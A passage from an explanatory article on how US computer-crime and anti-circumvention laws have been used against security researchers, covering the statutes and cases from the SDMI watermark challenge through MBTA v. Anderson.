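# Legal threats against security researchers and the growth of research exemptions

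## The laws that reach security research

Security research is the practice of examining software, devices and networks for flaws that an attacker could exploit, usually so that someone can fix them. In the United States, companies have threatened and sued researchers who don't work for the product's maker, and prosecutors have charged a few, mostly under two federal statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 punishes access to a computer without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, which include most software. Since about 2006, regulators, courts, prosecutors and companies have given researchers some protection, but it is piecemeal and has gaps. People who want to test an AI company's models for dangerous behaviour now face the same problem, because they often have to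 use the company's own service on its terms.

### What the work involves

New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* (2021) describes how the think tank's Open Technology Institute tested internet-connected consumer products. Staff decompiled mobile apps, turning them back into code a person can read. They also watched the traffic between devices and the internet, and typed values into forms to try to break the app. No manufacturer expects its customers to do any of this, but a security flaw lets someone make a system do something its designers did not plan, and the surest way to show that the flaw exists is to make the system do it.

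On 20 January 2021, for example, researchers at the British firm Pen Test Partners privately told the exercise-bike company Peloton that its servers were leaking information. The flaws had exposed the data of millions of people who took its classes, and Peloton had fixed them by the time the researchers published in May. A criminal looking for the same data would have started in much the same way. The researchers differed in their purpose and in what they did with the discovery, but Congress put no general exemption for good-faith research into either statute. The Open Technology Institute tested fewer products and published fewer findings than it might have because it was concerned about penalties under the two laws.

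### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Congress passed a forerunner of the CFAA in 1984 and gave the law its present structure in 1986. The 1984 House committee report cited the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager looking for video games breaks into a military computer, as a realistic picture of what someone could reach with a home computer. Congress was targeting break-ins, but the law covers more than that. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2020) counts seven categories of prohibited conduct and calls the act much broader than its usual label, "anti-hacking law", suggests.

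Researchers worry most about paragraph (a)(2). According to the official text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, or go beyond the access they were authorized to have, and in this way get information from a "protected computer". That term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one outside the United States, so in practice it covers nearly everything connected to the internet. The paragraph does not require theft, damage or profit.

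The word "intentionally" applies to the access. It excludes accidents but does not require a wish to do harm, so a researcher's good motives are not a defence. By contrast, the computer-fraud offence in paragraph (a)(4) requires an intent to defraud. Paragraph (a)(5) covers damage at three levels of fault: people who send code or commands and intentionally cause damage, people who break in and recklessly cause damage, and people whose unauthorized access results in damage and loss, whether or not they could have foreseen it. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so a test that knocks somebody's live server offline could qualify.

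Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mostly depends on authorization, but Congress never defined "without authorization". It did define "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". This definition doesn't help much, because it leaves open what a person is entitled to obtain. According to *The Cyber*, a 2017 Center for Democracy & Technology white paper on the legal position of researchers, lawyers generally take "without authorization" to describe an outsider and "exceeds authorized access" to describe an insider who goes beyond their permission. Courts disagreed for years over whether a company could make access criminal just by forbidding it in a written policy, until the Supreme Court read "exceeds authorized access" narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

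Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, advise that people who access only their own devices generally do not violate the CFAA, and that anyone who needs to access other people's devices should get the owner's permission, preferably in writing. In their example, a researcher tests a home alarm system installed in a friend's house. The friend can consent to tests of the equipment there and of the local network, but that consent does not cover hardware the system communicates with that belongs to someone else, such as the alarm company's servers.

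A first offence under paragraph (a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the access furthered another crime or civil wrong under federal or state law. The Center for Democracy & Technology objects particularly to the last of these grounds, because a prosecutor can cite a state computer-crime statute that covers the same conduct and so turn a misdemeanour into a felony. A person with an earlier conviction under the act faces up to ten years. Attempts and conspiracies are also offences. The judge must order a convicted defendant to forfeit their interest in any property they used to commit the offence, which for a researcher would probably mean their computers.

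The act also lets private parties sue. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may seek compensation and a court order to stop it, within two years of the violation or of discovering the damage. The plaintiff must show one of five aggravating factors. Four are harm to medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. The fifth, which a software company can most easily meet, is loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A plaintiff who relies on this factor alone can recover only economic damages. "Loss" means any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence and assessing the damage. Courts in some jurisdictions have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion, so a company may be able to reach $5,000 largely through what it spends on its own response. Since *Van Buren*, Park and Albert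 add, some lower courts have confined "loss" to technical harms.

### Section 1201 and its exceptions

Researchers who buy the device they test avoid most CFAA concerns, but section 1201 still bans them from breaking a lock on the device's software, even when nobody else's computer is involved.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* prohibits circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, which means to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. "Effectively" is a low standard, and courts have applied the section to measures that many researchers would consider weak, including the locks on DVDs and video games, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Software vendors have argued, or are likely to argue, that encryption and code signing (a check that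 a program comes from an approved source) also qualify. Circumvention requires actually defeating the lock, so working out on paper how to do it doesn't count.

Most courts hold a person liable for circumventing a digital lock even if they never infringe the copyright in the work it protects. Copying software to study it is very often allowed under fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as research and criticism. Fair use is a defence to infringement, but most courts hold that it is not a defence to a section 1201 claim, so a researcher may be entitled to read the code and still have no lawful way to get to it.

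Under a separate ban on tools, nobody may make, offer to the public or "otherwise traffic in" a technology if its primary purpose is circumvention, if it has only limited commercial use otherwise, or if its seller markets it for circumvention. Soldering irons and general-purpose debuggers are safe enough. Park and Albert are less sure about specialised tools for testing security, such as the widely used Metasploit, though no court has ruled on them. The ban also covers tools for bypassing copy controls, which stop people from reproducing a work they can already open, although the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* notes that bypassing a copy control is not in itself unlawful. Every three years, in a proceeding known as the triennial rulemaking, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on the act of circumvention, but Congress provided that nobody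 may use those exemptions as a defence to a claim about tools. An exemption can therefore allow a researcher to circumvent a control without allowing them to give a colleague the program that does it.

Anyone injured by a violation may sue, without having to meet a $5,000 threshold. Plaintiffs who would struggle to prove a financial loss can instead choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device, so a hundred acts could bring an award of $20,000 to $250,000. The judge may reduce or cancel the award if defendants prove that they had no reason to think they were breaking the law. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which could include the work of a consultant paid to test products. A first offence carries a maximum of five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Nonprofit educational institutions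 are exempt from the criminal penalties.

Congress foresaw some of the difficulty and wrote several permanent exceptions into section 1201. Three of them cover work close to what security researchers do.

Subsection (f) permits reverse engineering for the sole purpose of making an independently created program work with other programs. Someone who takes a program apart to see whether it is safe has a different purpose. The same limit applies to the results, which a person may share only to help programs work together.

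Subsection (g) permits research into flaws in encryption technologies "applied to copyrighted works", which some lawyers read as covering only encryption that protects films, music and similar works. Many security flaws do not involve encryption at all. Researchers must have obtained the work lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get authorization beforehand. They do not need to receive it, but asking alerts a company that might object. A judge would also consider whether they notified the copyright owner of their findings, and whether they are studying, employed or suitably trained in the field. The latter test does not favour self-taught researchers. Researchers may give their tools only to collaborators or to someone who is checking the work.

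Subsection (j), on security testing, in practice helps least with the cases researchers care about. It defines security testing as accessing a computer, solely to test or correct a flaw in good faith, "with the authorization of the owner or operator". Researchers who bought the computer they are testing can argue that they are the owner and authorize themselves. To test someone else's computer they need consent, and an outsider who suspects a company of carelessness is unlikely to get it. One factor a judge considers is whether the tester used the results solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer. Publishing the results so that other customers can protect themselves fits that wording poorly. The permission to distribute testing tools is nearly circular, since it applies only if the tool does not otherwise violate the ban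 on tools.

Exceptions (g) and (j) also don't apply if the research breaks any other law, including the CFAA, which Congress named specifically. Doubt about what "authorization" means under the CFAA therefore creates doubt about whether the exceptions apply. Park and Albert report that few defendants have tried to invoke the permanent exceptions in court and none has succeeded. In 2000 a federal court in New York rejected a defence based on (j). The U.S. Copyright Office, which administers the section, later accepted part of the criticism in its June 2017 report to Congress. The Office's *Section 1201 Study* summarises the report, which found the basic framework sound but recommended wider exceptions for security and encryption research.

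### Contracts and other private claims

In a contract claim, the plaintiff needs to show only that the researcher agreed to certain terms and then violated them, not that the researcher broke into a system or bypassed a digital lock. The agreement may be a software licence, the terms of service of a website or online product, or a non-disclosure agreement. Many licences prohibit reverse engineering, and Park and Albert consider such clauses generally enforceable.

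Many of these claims are weakest on whether the researcher agreed to the terms. Courts will usually not enforce terms against people who had no meaningful notice of them, though someone who created an account will find it harder to plead ignorance. In the alarm example, a researcher who borrows the friend's system without accepting any terms cannot be in breach of the friend's contract, but one who installs the company's software and clicks "I agree" might be in breach. Breach of contract is not a crime, and damages for a minor breach tend to be small. The company is more likely to close the account, which is a modest penalty for a researcher who has the product but a serious one for someone who can study it only through the company's servers. Park and Albert's table matching research activities to areas of law lists only contract law for sending queries to a company's programming interface.

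Trade-secret law protects confidential business information, but it generally allows reverse engineering unless the researcher has promised not to do it, so the risk falls mainly on former employees and others with inside knowledge. To win a defamation claim over published research, a company must show that the publication made a false statement of fact that hurt its reputation and, if the matter is of public concern, that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Park and Albert's list of eight legal risks also includes ordinary copyright infringement, the Wiretap Act's limits on intercepting other people's communications, and export controls on encryption, which the government has never enforced against researchers.

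### Letters, lawsuits, injunctions and prosecutions

Accounts of researchers in legal trouble often conflate four events that differ in who can start them and how they can affect the researcher.

A cease-and-desist letter is a private demand to stop. Anyone can send one without involving a court, whether or not they have a good claim. The recipient does not have to reply and generally does not have to comply. The one significant exception is that some courts have treated a letter, combined with contract terms, as evidence that the company had withdrawn authorization, so continuing the research afterwards may violate the CFAA. Otherwise, the letter puts pressure on the researcher through worry and expense. The researcher has to find a lawyer who understands the field, and may also have to persuade an employer or university whose own lawyers often do not understand it and would prefer to avoid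 the risk. If the researcher gives up, there is usually no public record. New America calls such letters an all-too-common tool of intimidation and says that nobody can know how many stopped research without leading to a lawsuit.

A private party begins a civil suit by filing a complaint in court. Park and Albert think most companies will not sue, given the expense and bad publicity. In rare cases, a company may sue to deter others, even if it expects to lose money or lose the case. A researcher who wins such a case has still spent time and money on the defence. Some lawyers and university clinics represent researchers for free. In a section 1201 case, the judge has discretion to order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, but the CFAA's civil provision has no rule on fees. Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which target suits meant to silence people on public matters. These laws let a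 defendant get a weak case dismissed early and sometimes recover fees.

An injunction is a judge's order to do something or to stop, and in these disputes the most feared kind forbids a talk or a paper. A company has to sue to get one, but it can ask for a temporary order before the court has decided who is right. Ignoring the order brings further penalties even if the underlying claim is weak. In Section 1201 cases, Congress barred judges from using their powers under the statute to impose a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) on expression that the First Amendment protects. The CFAA's civil provision has no equivalent language, although the First Amendment still applies. Much of the harm comes from timing, because an order that lasts only ten days is enough to stop a talk at a conference that week.

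A company may complain to the police or the FBI, but only federal, state or tribal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and they can decline even when they believe that someone technically broke the law. In 2022 the Justice Department told its attorneys not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind courts. A criminal conviction, unlike a civil suit, can lead to prison and a criminal record, and even defendants who win have had to pay for a defence while their liberty was at stake. Prosecutions for security research are very uncommon. In 2017 the Center for Democracy & Technology knew of only one person whom the federal government had prosecuted for security research as such, Andrew Auernheimer. It had no clear figures on how many researchers federal agents had investigated but never charged, and the researchers it interviewed said that the risks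 of both prosecution and civil suits affected when and how they did certain work.

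## The first copyright threats against researchers, 2000 to 2003

The best-known early use of section 1201 against researchers concerned work that the music industry had invited. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of more than 180 companies, was choosing a technology to control the copying of digital music. In an open letter of 6 September 2000, it invited anyone to test the six candidates: "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them." Four were watermarks, which are signals hidden in a recording and meant to be inaudible. A music player that followed SDMI's rules would check the watermark and refuse to play a song if someone had compressed it, as people usually did before sharing music online.

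Participants first had to click "I Agree" to a contract. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, later reproduced the terms in its *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2001), filed on behalf of some of the participants. The contract let participants attack the supplied files during the challenge, which lasted about three weeks, but the companies reserved their DMCA rights over any act it did not expressly authorize. SDMI offered up to $10,000 for each technology broken, but winners had to sign over the rights to their attack and keep its details secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and eight colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and elsewhere turned down the money so that they could publish.

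### What Felten's group found

*Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes the contest. For each watermark, SDMI supplied a song without the watermark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. Contestants had to remove the watermark from this last song without spoiling the sound. An automated checker on SDMI's website, which the contestants called the oracle, told them whether they had succeeded. SDMI did not explain how any of the watermarks worked.

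For the first technology, the group cut the music into short frames and divided the frequency spectrum of the marked song by that of the unmarked one to find the change that marking had made at each frequency. They then divided the second song's spectrum by the same figures, and the oracle accepted the result. The attack required almost no understanding of the scheme, so they went on to study it. They found pairs of faint echoes whose delays changed every fiftieth of a second, in a sequence that seemed to repeat every sixteen frames. In a patent search, they found a matching design from a firm that had since become part of Verance, which sold audio watermarks.

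The other three watermarks were easier to explain. One left gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz, which the group filled with random values. Another added bursts around 1,350 hertz, and the group defeated it both by shifting the song's pitch about a quarter-tone and by filtering out that band. For the last, they varied the song's timing by up to 0.6 milliseconds.

The two remaining technologies seemed designed to stop people from compiling their own CDs. One added a short authenticating track, calculated from the disc's table of contents. The group could find only 16 bits in it, repeated five times in different orders, which allows 65,536 possible tracks, few enough to fit on one CD. Among the 100 examples SDMI supplied, two pairs matched, which would happen only about 0.25% of the time if all 16 bits varied freely. But the oracle for this technology never worked, so the group could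 not confirm an attack. SDMI supplied no music to analyse for the other technology. In their paper, the researchers claimed to have defeated the four watermarks, while their lawyers later counted five successes. The music companies disputed the results, and the researchers acknowledged a debate about whether their attacks had damaged the sound.

### The letter of April 2001

The Information Hiding Workshop, a peer-reviewed conference in Pittsburgh, accepted the paper, which was to be presented on 26 April 2001. At the end of March, Felten sent a copy to Joseph Winograd, Verance's chief technology officer, who had asked for one. Winograd objected to the inclusion of exact frequencies and other measurements, which he thought would help people remove watermarks without adding anything to the science.

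Three days after that objection, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and secretary of the SDMI Foundation. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, argued that publication would breach the click-through agreement, which allowed attacks on the samples but did not expressly authorize publication. The agreement reserved the companies' DMCA rights over everything it did not expressly authorize, so he warned that publication could lead to "actions under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act".

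The last step does not follow, because reserving rights does not create new ones. Publishing the paper could violate section 1201 only if that section already prohibited it. SDMI had permitted the attacks, and the ban on the act of circumvention took effect only on 28 October 2000, after the challenge had closed. A DMCA claim would therefore have depended on a scientific paper counting as a circumvention tool.

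Oppenheim asked the group to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He also sent the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the chair worked. Howard Ende, the general counsel, had no doubt that the letter was a legal threat. In a declaration published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2001), he recalled asking Oppenheim to explain its legal basis and never getting an answer.

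Negotiations with Verance followed. Winograd sent 25 requests for changes, more than half of them about technologies that apparently belonged to other companies. The programme chair wanted everyone to agree in writing before the talk could go ahead, but the workshop's committee overruled him two days before the presentation. The researchers withdrew anyway, fearing a lawsuit against themselves, their employers and the organisers. Felten announced the withdrawal at the workshop, and Oppenheim issued a statement the same day that SDMI had never intended to sue (Salon, 2001).

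### Felten v. RIAA

On 6 June 2001 Felten, seven of his co-authors and USENIX, an association that had accepted the paper for its security conference, sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US Attorney General. They sought a declaratory judgment (a ruling that settles a legal question before the other side has sued) that the paper and two related works violated neither the DMCA nor the click-through agreement, and that the First Amendment protected such publications. USENIX also feared prosecution, because it earned money from its conferences and the DMCA's criminal provision covers violations for financial gain.

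Cary Sherman of the RIAA called Felten's lawsuit "inexplicable" because the RIAA had said it would not sue the researchers (*Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman on Felten Lawsuit*, 2001). Craver presented the paper at the USENIX conference in August 2001 with the companies' assurance that they would take no action. IT World Canada reported that Felten told the audience this was only a partial victory because the assurance did not cover the group's other work. The two sides had also drafted an agreement barring the companies from suing over the three existing works, but the companies would not sign unless the researchers dropped the case.

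Lawyers for the Department of Justice (2001) argued that the ban on tools did not apply to Felten's group. The ban covers technology "primarily designed" for circumvention, and the lawyers said that a program's ability to break a control did not prove that this was its author's main purpose. Felten's group wanted to improve such controls and published for other scientists. But the lawyers added in a footnote that academic work was not automatically immune and that the department could reach its own view of anyone's purpose.

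Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case on 28 November 2001. Federal courts can decide only actual disputes, and according to the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001), Brown saw none and compared the plaintiffs to Don Quixote mistaking windmills for giants. The companies had repeatedly said they would not sue over the papers, the researchers had published them, and no prosecutor had threatened anyone.

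Brown dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so he did not interpret the click-through agreement or decide whether a paper could be an illegal tool or whether the First Amendment protected it. He considered whether the statute's research exceptions would apply in a prosecution and said, "I don't know". He told the plaintiffs they could come back if they ever had a real dispute.

The decision left researchers with little chance of getting a ruling in advance. Brown held it against the group that they called the statute unclear rather than saying they planned to violate it, but people usually seek a ruling because the law is unclear. A company could also scare a researcher out of presenting a paper at a conference and later avoid a ruling by promising not to sue over that paper. Brown's objection to ruling on future papers was stronger, because they had not been written and he would have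 had to guess their contents.

The group decided not to appeal. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), Felten said they would have preferred an enforceable ruling but would take the government and the industry at their word. The same release quoted the government as saying that scientists studying access controls were not subject to the DMCA, though the Justice Department's earlier footnote was worded more cautiously.

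### Sklyarov and ElcomSoft

While Felten's suit was pending, federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a programmer who had just spoken at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas in July 2001. His talk was about the Advanced eBook Processor, a program sold by his employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft. It removed restrictions on copying, printing and distributing electronic books in an Adobe format. A judge at first held Sklyarov without bail. Adobe asked for his release, as ITPro Today's *Grand Jury Indicts Russian Company and Programmer* (2001) reported, but prosecutors went ahead with the case, and he faced up to 25 years in prison.

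Prosecutors charged Sklyarov over ElcomSoft's program, not his talk. The Department of Justice's *Sklyarov & Elcomsoft Charged* (2001) announced an indictment accusing Sklyarov and his employer of conspiracy and of trafficking in tools that defeat copy controls. Section 1201 bans tools for bypassing copy controls but not the act of bypassing them, so a customer who used the program to print a book they had bought would not have violated it, but the company that sold them the program could face criminal charges. ElcomSoft had offered the program for about ten days and sold around 20 copies, nine of them in the United States, according to KMAX. One American buyer was Los Alamos National Laboratory.

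Prosecutors later dropped the charges against Sklyarov on condition that he testify at ElcomSoft's trial. The company argued that American courts had no jurisdiction over it and that the law was unconstitutional. Judge Ronald Whyte rejected both arguments. In *United States v. Elcom Ltd* (2002), he accepted that computer code can be speech but held that Congress had banned such programs for what they do, whatever ideas they express.

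The criminal provision requires a wilful violation, and the lawyers at the trial argued at length about what that meant. According to a news report quoted in *ElcomSoft verdict* (2002), Whyte told the jurors that offering a product that could violate copyrights was not enough to convict. They had to find that ElcomSoft's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to break the law. Sklyarov and the company's president both testified that they had not thought the program was illegal.

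The jury acquitted ElcomSoft on all counts on 17 December 2002. The foreman, Dennis Strader, told reporters that the jurors thought the product was illegal but did not believe the company had meant to break the law. ElcomSoft's executives had admitted in court that they knew about the DMCA, as *Verdict Seen As Blow to DMCA* (2002) noted. Evidently the jurors did not think this proved that the executives knew the law prohibited their program.

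Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, welcomed the verdict but said in IDG's *Verdict Delivers Blow to the DMCA* that it set no direct precedent, because jurors do not have to give written reasons. It also did not protect researchers from civil suits, in which the company does not have to prove wilfulness. A researcher who has received a lawyer's letter about section 1201 might also find it harder than ElcomSoft did to persuade a jury that they did not know their work was illegal.

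### Hewlett-Packard and SunnComm

In July 2002, Hewlett-Packard (HP) invoked the DMCA over a flaw in its own operating system, Tru64 Unix. Someone connected with SNOsoft, a loose group of security researchers, had published code that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer running Tru64. HP vice-president Kent Ferson wrote to the group on 29 July that they could face fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison, citing the DMCA and the CFAA.

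HP withdrew the threat within days, after press coverage and criticism from security researchers. It said it would not use the DMCA to stifle research or block information that helped customers protect their systems. HP had little to gain from a lawsuit, because the code was already public and its customers needed to know about the flaw. The copyright claim was also strained, since the code took over a computer rather than giving access to a film, song or book.

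J. Alex Halderman, one of Felten's graduate students, received a similar threat in October 2003. He had studied MediaMax, copy-protection software that SunnComm supplied for music CDs. MediaMax relied on Windows to run a program automatically when someone inserted the disc, and Halderman pointed out that users could prevent this by holding down the Shift key. SunnComm said it would sue, claiming that his paper had helped reduce its market value by more than $10 million. It also suggested that he had violated the DMCA by identifying the hidden files that users would have to remove.

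SunnComm changed its mind a day later. Its chief executive, Peter Jacobs, said that he did not want to discourage research and that a lawsuit would not undo the harm. The company would also have had to argue in court that telling people about the Shift key amounted to distributing a circumvention tool.

### The copyright owners' case

Copyright owners had better arguments for section 1201 than these threats suggest. Congress passed it to carry out two international treaties and to encourage companies to sell creative works online. A digital copy is as good as the original, so one person who breaks a lock can supply everyone else. Copyright owners cannot realistically sue every listener who makes a copy, but they can sue the few people who distribute tools for breaking the locks. Only locks that can be broken need legal protection, so an expert's ability to break one is not a good reason to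 withhold that protection.

Publishing a flaw can also do more lasting harm to a copyright owner than to a software company, which can usually send its customers a patch. Oppenheim noted in his letter that DVD-Audio discs already used Verance's watermark. Verance could not change the watermark on discs people had bought. The group's paper included code for two of the attacks, so one of Verance's lawyers had some reason to call it a recipe. If judges exempted every program whose author called it research, a company like ElcomSoft could claim the exemption by publishing a paper alongside its product.

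These arguments support a ban on selling ElcomSoft's program better than they support suppressing Felten's paper. Craver and colleagues pointed out that SDMI had given contestants less information than a real infringer would have, and that an infringer would presumably ignore the click-through agreement. If nine researchers could defeat four watermarks in about three weeks under those conditions, skilled infringers could probably do it too. Keeping the paper secret would mainly have stopped record companies and the public from learning how weak the technology was. Winograd's requests about other companies' watermarks also showed that a company able to vet research might ask for more than it needed to protect its own product.

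### How researchers responded

Of the four disputes, only ElcomSoft's reached a verdict, and it concerned a commercial product. The RIAA, HP and SunnComm never filed claims against the researchers they had threatened. The RIAA's letter had the most effect because it was dated 9 April, only 16 days before the conference opened, which left the researchers and their universities little time to work out whether the claim was valid. HP and SunnComm made their threats after publication, too late to suppress the work.

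Felten's co-authors also became cautious about work that the RIAA had not mentioned. Min Wu removed a chapter of her doctoral dissertation from the web. Her adviser, Bede Liu, tried to withdraw a shorter paper from another conference, but the organisers had already produced the CDs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* summarises similar decisions that other researchers described in declarations supporting the lawsuit. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, said that he had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel system for protecting digital video, but would not publish the details because he sometimes travelled to the United States. Alan Cox, a programmer at Red Hat's British company, was unwilling to serve on a USENIX programme committee because he feared prosecution.

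The Justice Department thought the plaintiffs' fears were inconsistent. Felten had published a detailed attack on SDMI's technology but said he was afraid to write a general article for *Scientific American*. Wu had agreed to publish her chapter in a book but was afraid to revise it. Much of this difference is explained by the companies' assurances, which covered the three works attached to the complaint, including Wu's chapter as submitted, but not a revised version or a new article. Felten's lawyer also worried that writing for *Scientific American* could count as a violation for financial gain because the magazine paid its contributors.

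The declarations came from one side of a lawsuit and cannot show how many researchers made similar choices. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues later surveyed more than 100 researchers for *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, and almost a quarter reported legal threats or action over their work.

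## Computer-crime cases against people who exposed flaws, 2002 to 2014

Hewlett-Packard cited the CFAA in its 2002 letter to SNOsoft but never had to show a judge how publishing a flaw could be a computer crime. That same year, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles convinced a judge that it could be. They had charged Bret McDanel, who e-mailed a company's customers to warn them that other people could read their messages.

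### McDanel and the meaning of "damage"

McDanel had run security at Tornado Development, a company near Los Angeles whose customers read their e-mail, voicemail and faxes through a website. According to Sprigman (2003), in *The Federal Government’s Strange Cyber-Defamation Case Against Bret McDanel*, Tornado's system put each customer's login credentials in the address of the page they were viewing. Browsers commonly send a website the address of the page a visitor has just left. If a customer went straight from Tornado's site to another one, the second site's logs could record the credentials, and anyone who could read them could open the customer's account.

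McDanel reported the flaw while he worked at Tornado. Eight months after leaving, he found that the company had not fixed it and did not plan to, and he warned former colleagues that he would act on his own. Between 31 August and 5 September 2000, he e-mailed about 5,600 customers under the name "Secret Squirrel" and directed them to a web page with the details. Tornado shut down its system, tried to delete his message from customers' accounts, and eventually fixed the flaw.

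Prosecutors would have had trouble arguing that McDanel had broken in, because Tornado had let him keep his account when he left. They instead charged him under paragraph (a)(5)(A) of the CFAA, which applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and in doing so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Prosecutors normally use it against people who spread viruses and worms.

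Prosecutors argued that the e-mails had caused damage by overloading Tornado's mail server. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Opening Brief in McDanel Filed* (2003), they also argued that McDanel had caused damage by reporting the flaw, which impaired the system's integrity because readers might use the information to break in. Judge Lourdes Baird, sitting without a jury, convicted him and sentenced him to 16 months in prison.

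The overload theory was at least technically possible. McDanel had sent the messages in bursts of more than six a second, and a witness testified that they were enough to burden the server. Sprigman thought it absurd that they could burden a competently run mail system. According to Radcliff's *Jailbird appeals in bug disclosure case*, McDanel's lawyers argued on appeal that Tornado had taken its servers down to repair the flaw, and that the trial judge had wrongly thrown out expert testimony on the point. McDanel was not an ideal test case, since he had once broken into another former employer's system in a dispute over unpaid wages.

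The integrity theory threatened many more people. Tornado's software was as insecure after the e-mail as before it. If telling people about a flaw counts as damage, then anyone who deliberately publishes one, including a researcher issuing an ordinary security advisory, has intended damage, and the statute's intent requirement no longer protects them.

Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at Stanford, took the appeal for free. In October 2003, before the Ninth Circuit had ruled, the government asked it to reverse the conviction. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Admits Convicted Man Is No Hacker* (2003) quoted the prosecutors' concession that releasing information about a vulnerability did not "by itself" impair a system's integrity. A spokesman for the US attorney's office could not recall another such request in his seven years there. The court reversed the conviction, according to the Stanford Center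 for Internet and Society.

McDanel had already served his sentence. Investigators had seized his fiancée's computers, which forced her to close her business. After his release he needed permission to use a computer in any job, and the only work he had found was as a ski instructor, at $80 a week. The concession was also limited, because the words "by itself" left room to prosecute someone who published a flaw so that others would exploit it. Because the two sides now agreed, the judges had little occasion to explain what "integrity" meant.

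### Cisco and Michael Lynn

In July 2005 Cisco, whose routers direct much of the internet's traffic, sued the researcher Michael Lynn and within about a day obtained lasting limits on his speech, without relying on the CFAA. Lynn, who worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), had found a way for a remote attacker to take full control of a Cisco router. Cisco had patched the flaw that April, but a patch protects only the customers who install it, and Lynn thought someone might write a worm that spread from router to router.

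Lynn was due to speak at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Cisco and ISS prepared a substitute talk that covered the flaw but left out Cisco's code and pointers that could help an attacker. Cisco said the companies were told they could not present it. Lynn had his own backup talk on internet telephony, but on the morning of 27 July he resigned from ISS and gave the original presentation.

eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005) reported that the two companies sued Lynn and Black Hat that day, with claims including copyright infringement and misappropriation of trade secrets. Cisco said it objected to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw, not to his finding it. That position is more reasonable than Tornado's, since Cisco had already issued a fix and was willing to have somebody discuss the problem in public. But the companies had asked the court to rule on who owned the material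 in the talk, which has little to do with whether a disclosure is responsible.

The case settled on 28 July. Lynn accepted a permanent injunction that barred him from reverse engineering or doing security research with any Cisco code he had, The Register (2005) reported. He also had to hand over his information about the flaw. He and Jeff Moss, who ran the conference, agreed not to distribute the presentation, according to Computer Weekly's *Cisco, Black Hat litigation comes to a close*. Black Hat spent more than three months dealing with lawyers before the companies dropped their case against it, and it had to let the companies wipe its records of the talk.

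Lynn had already given his talk, so the suit failed to keep the flaw secret. It mainly restricted what he could do next. Because the parties had agreed to the injunction, the court never ruled on whether the slides infringed Cisco's copyright or whether it could have imposed the same restrictions without Lynn's consent.

### MBTA v. Anderson

The theory behind McDanel's conviction reappeared in a civil suit five years after the government abandoned it. Zack Anderson, R.J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had studied the tickets of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway. Riders paid with a CharlieTicket, which had a magnetic stripe, or a CharlieCard, a reusable stored-value card. The students used published research on such cards to confirm that an attacker could change the data on both.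 They could rewrite a CharlieTicket to hold up to $655.36, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper.

The students wrote up the work for their professor, Ronald Rivest, who gave it an A, and they planned to present it at the Def Con conference on Sunday 10 August 2008. On 4 August they met an MBTA police detective, who brought an FBI agent. According to *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa’s Response* (2008), a court filing by their lawyers at EFF, they left the meeting believing that the agency wanted a short confidential report on the flaws, and they delivered one. On the afternoon of 8 August, when they were already in Nevada, the MBTA sued them and MIT.

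Judge Douglas Woodlock, who was on duty that weekend, heard the case on Saturday morning, with the students' lawyers on the telephone. He issued a temporary restraining order against providing any information that "would assist another in any material way" to get around the fare system's security, and the students did not give their talk. According to the Digital Media Law Project, which tracked legal threats against online speech, he reasoned that the talk would be a "transmission" of a program under paragraph (a)(5)(A) and that the possible harm to fare collection would be "damage". He also reasoned that if a listener later used the information to avoid paying, the students would have aided that crime.

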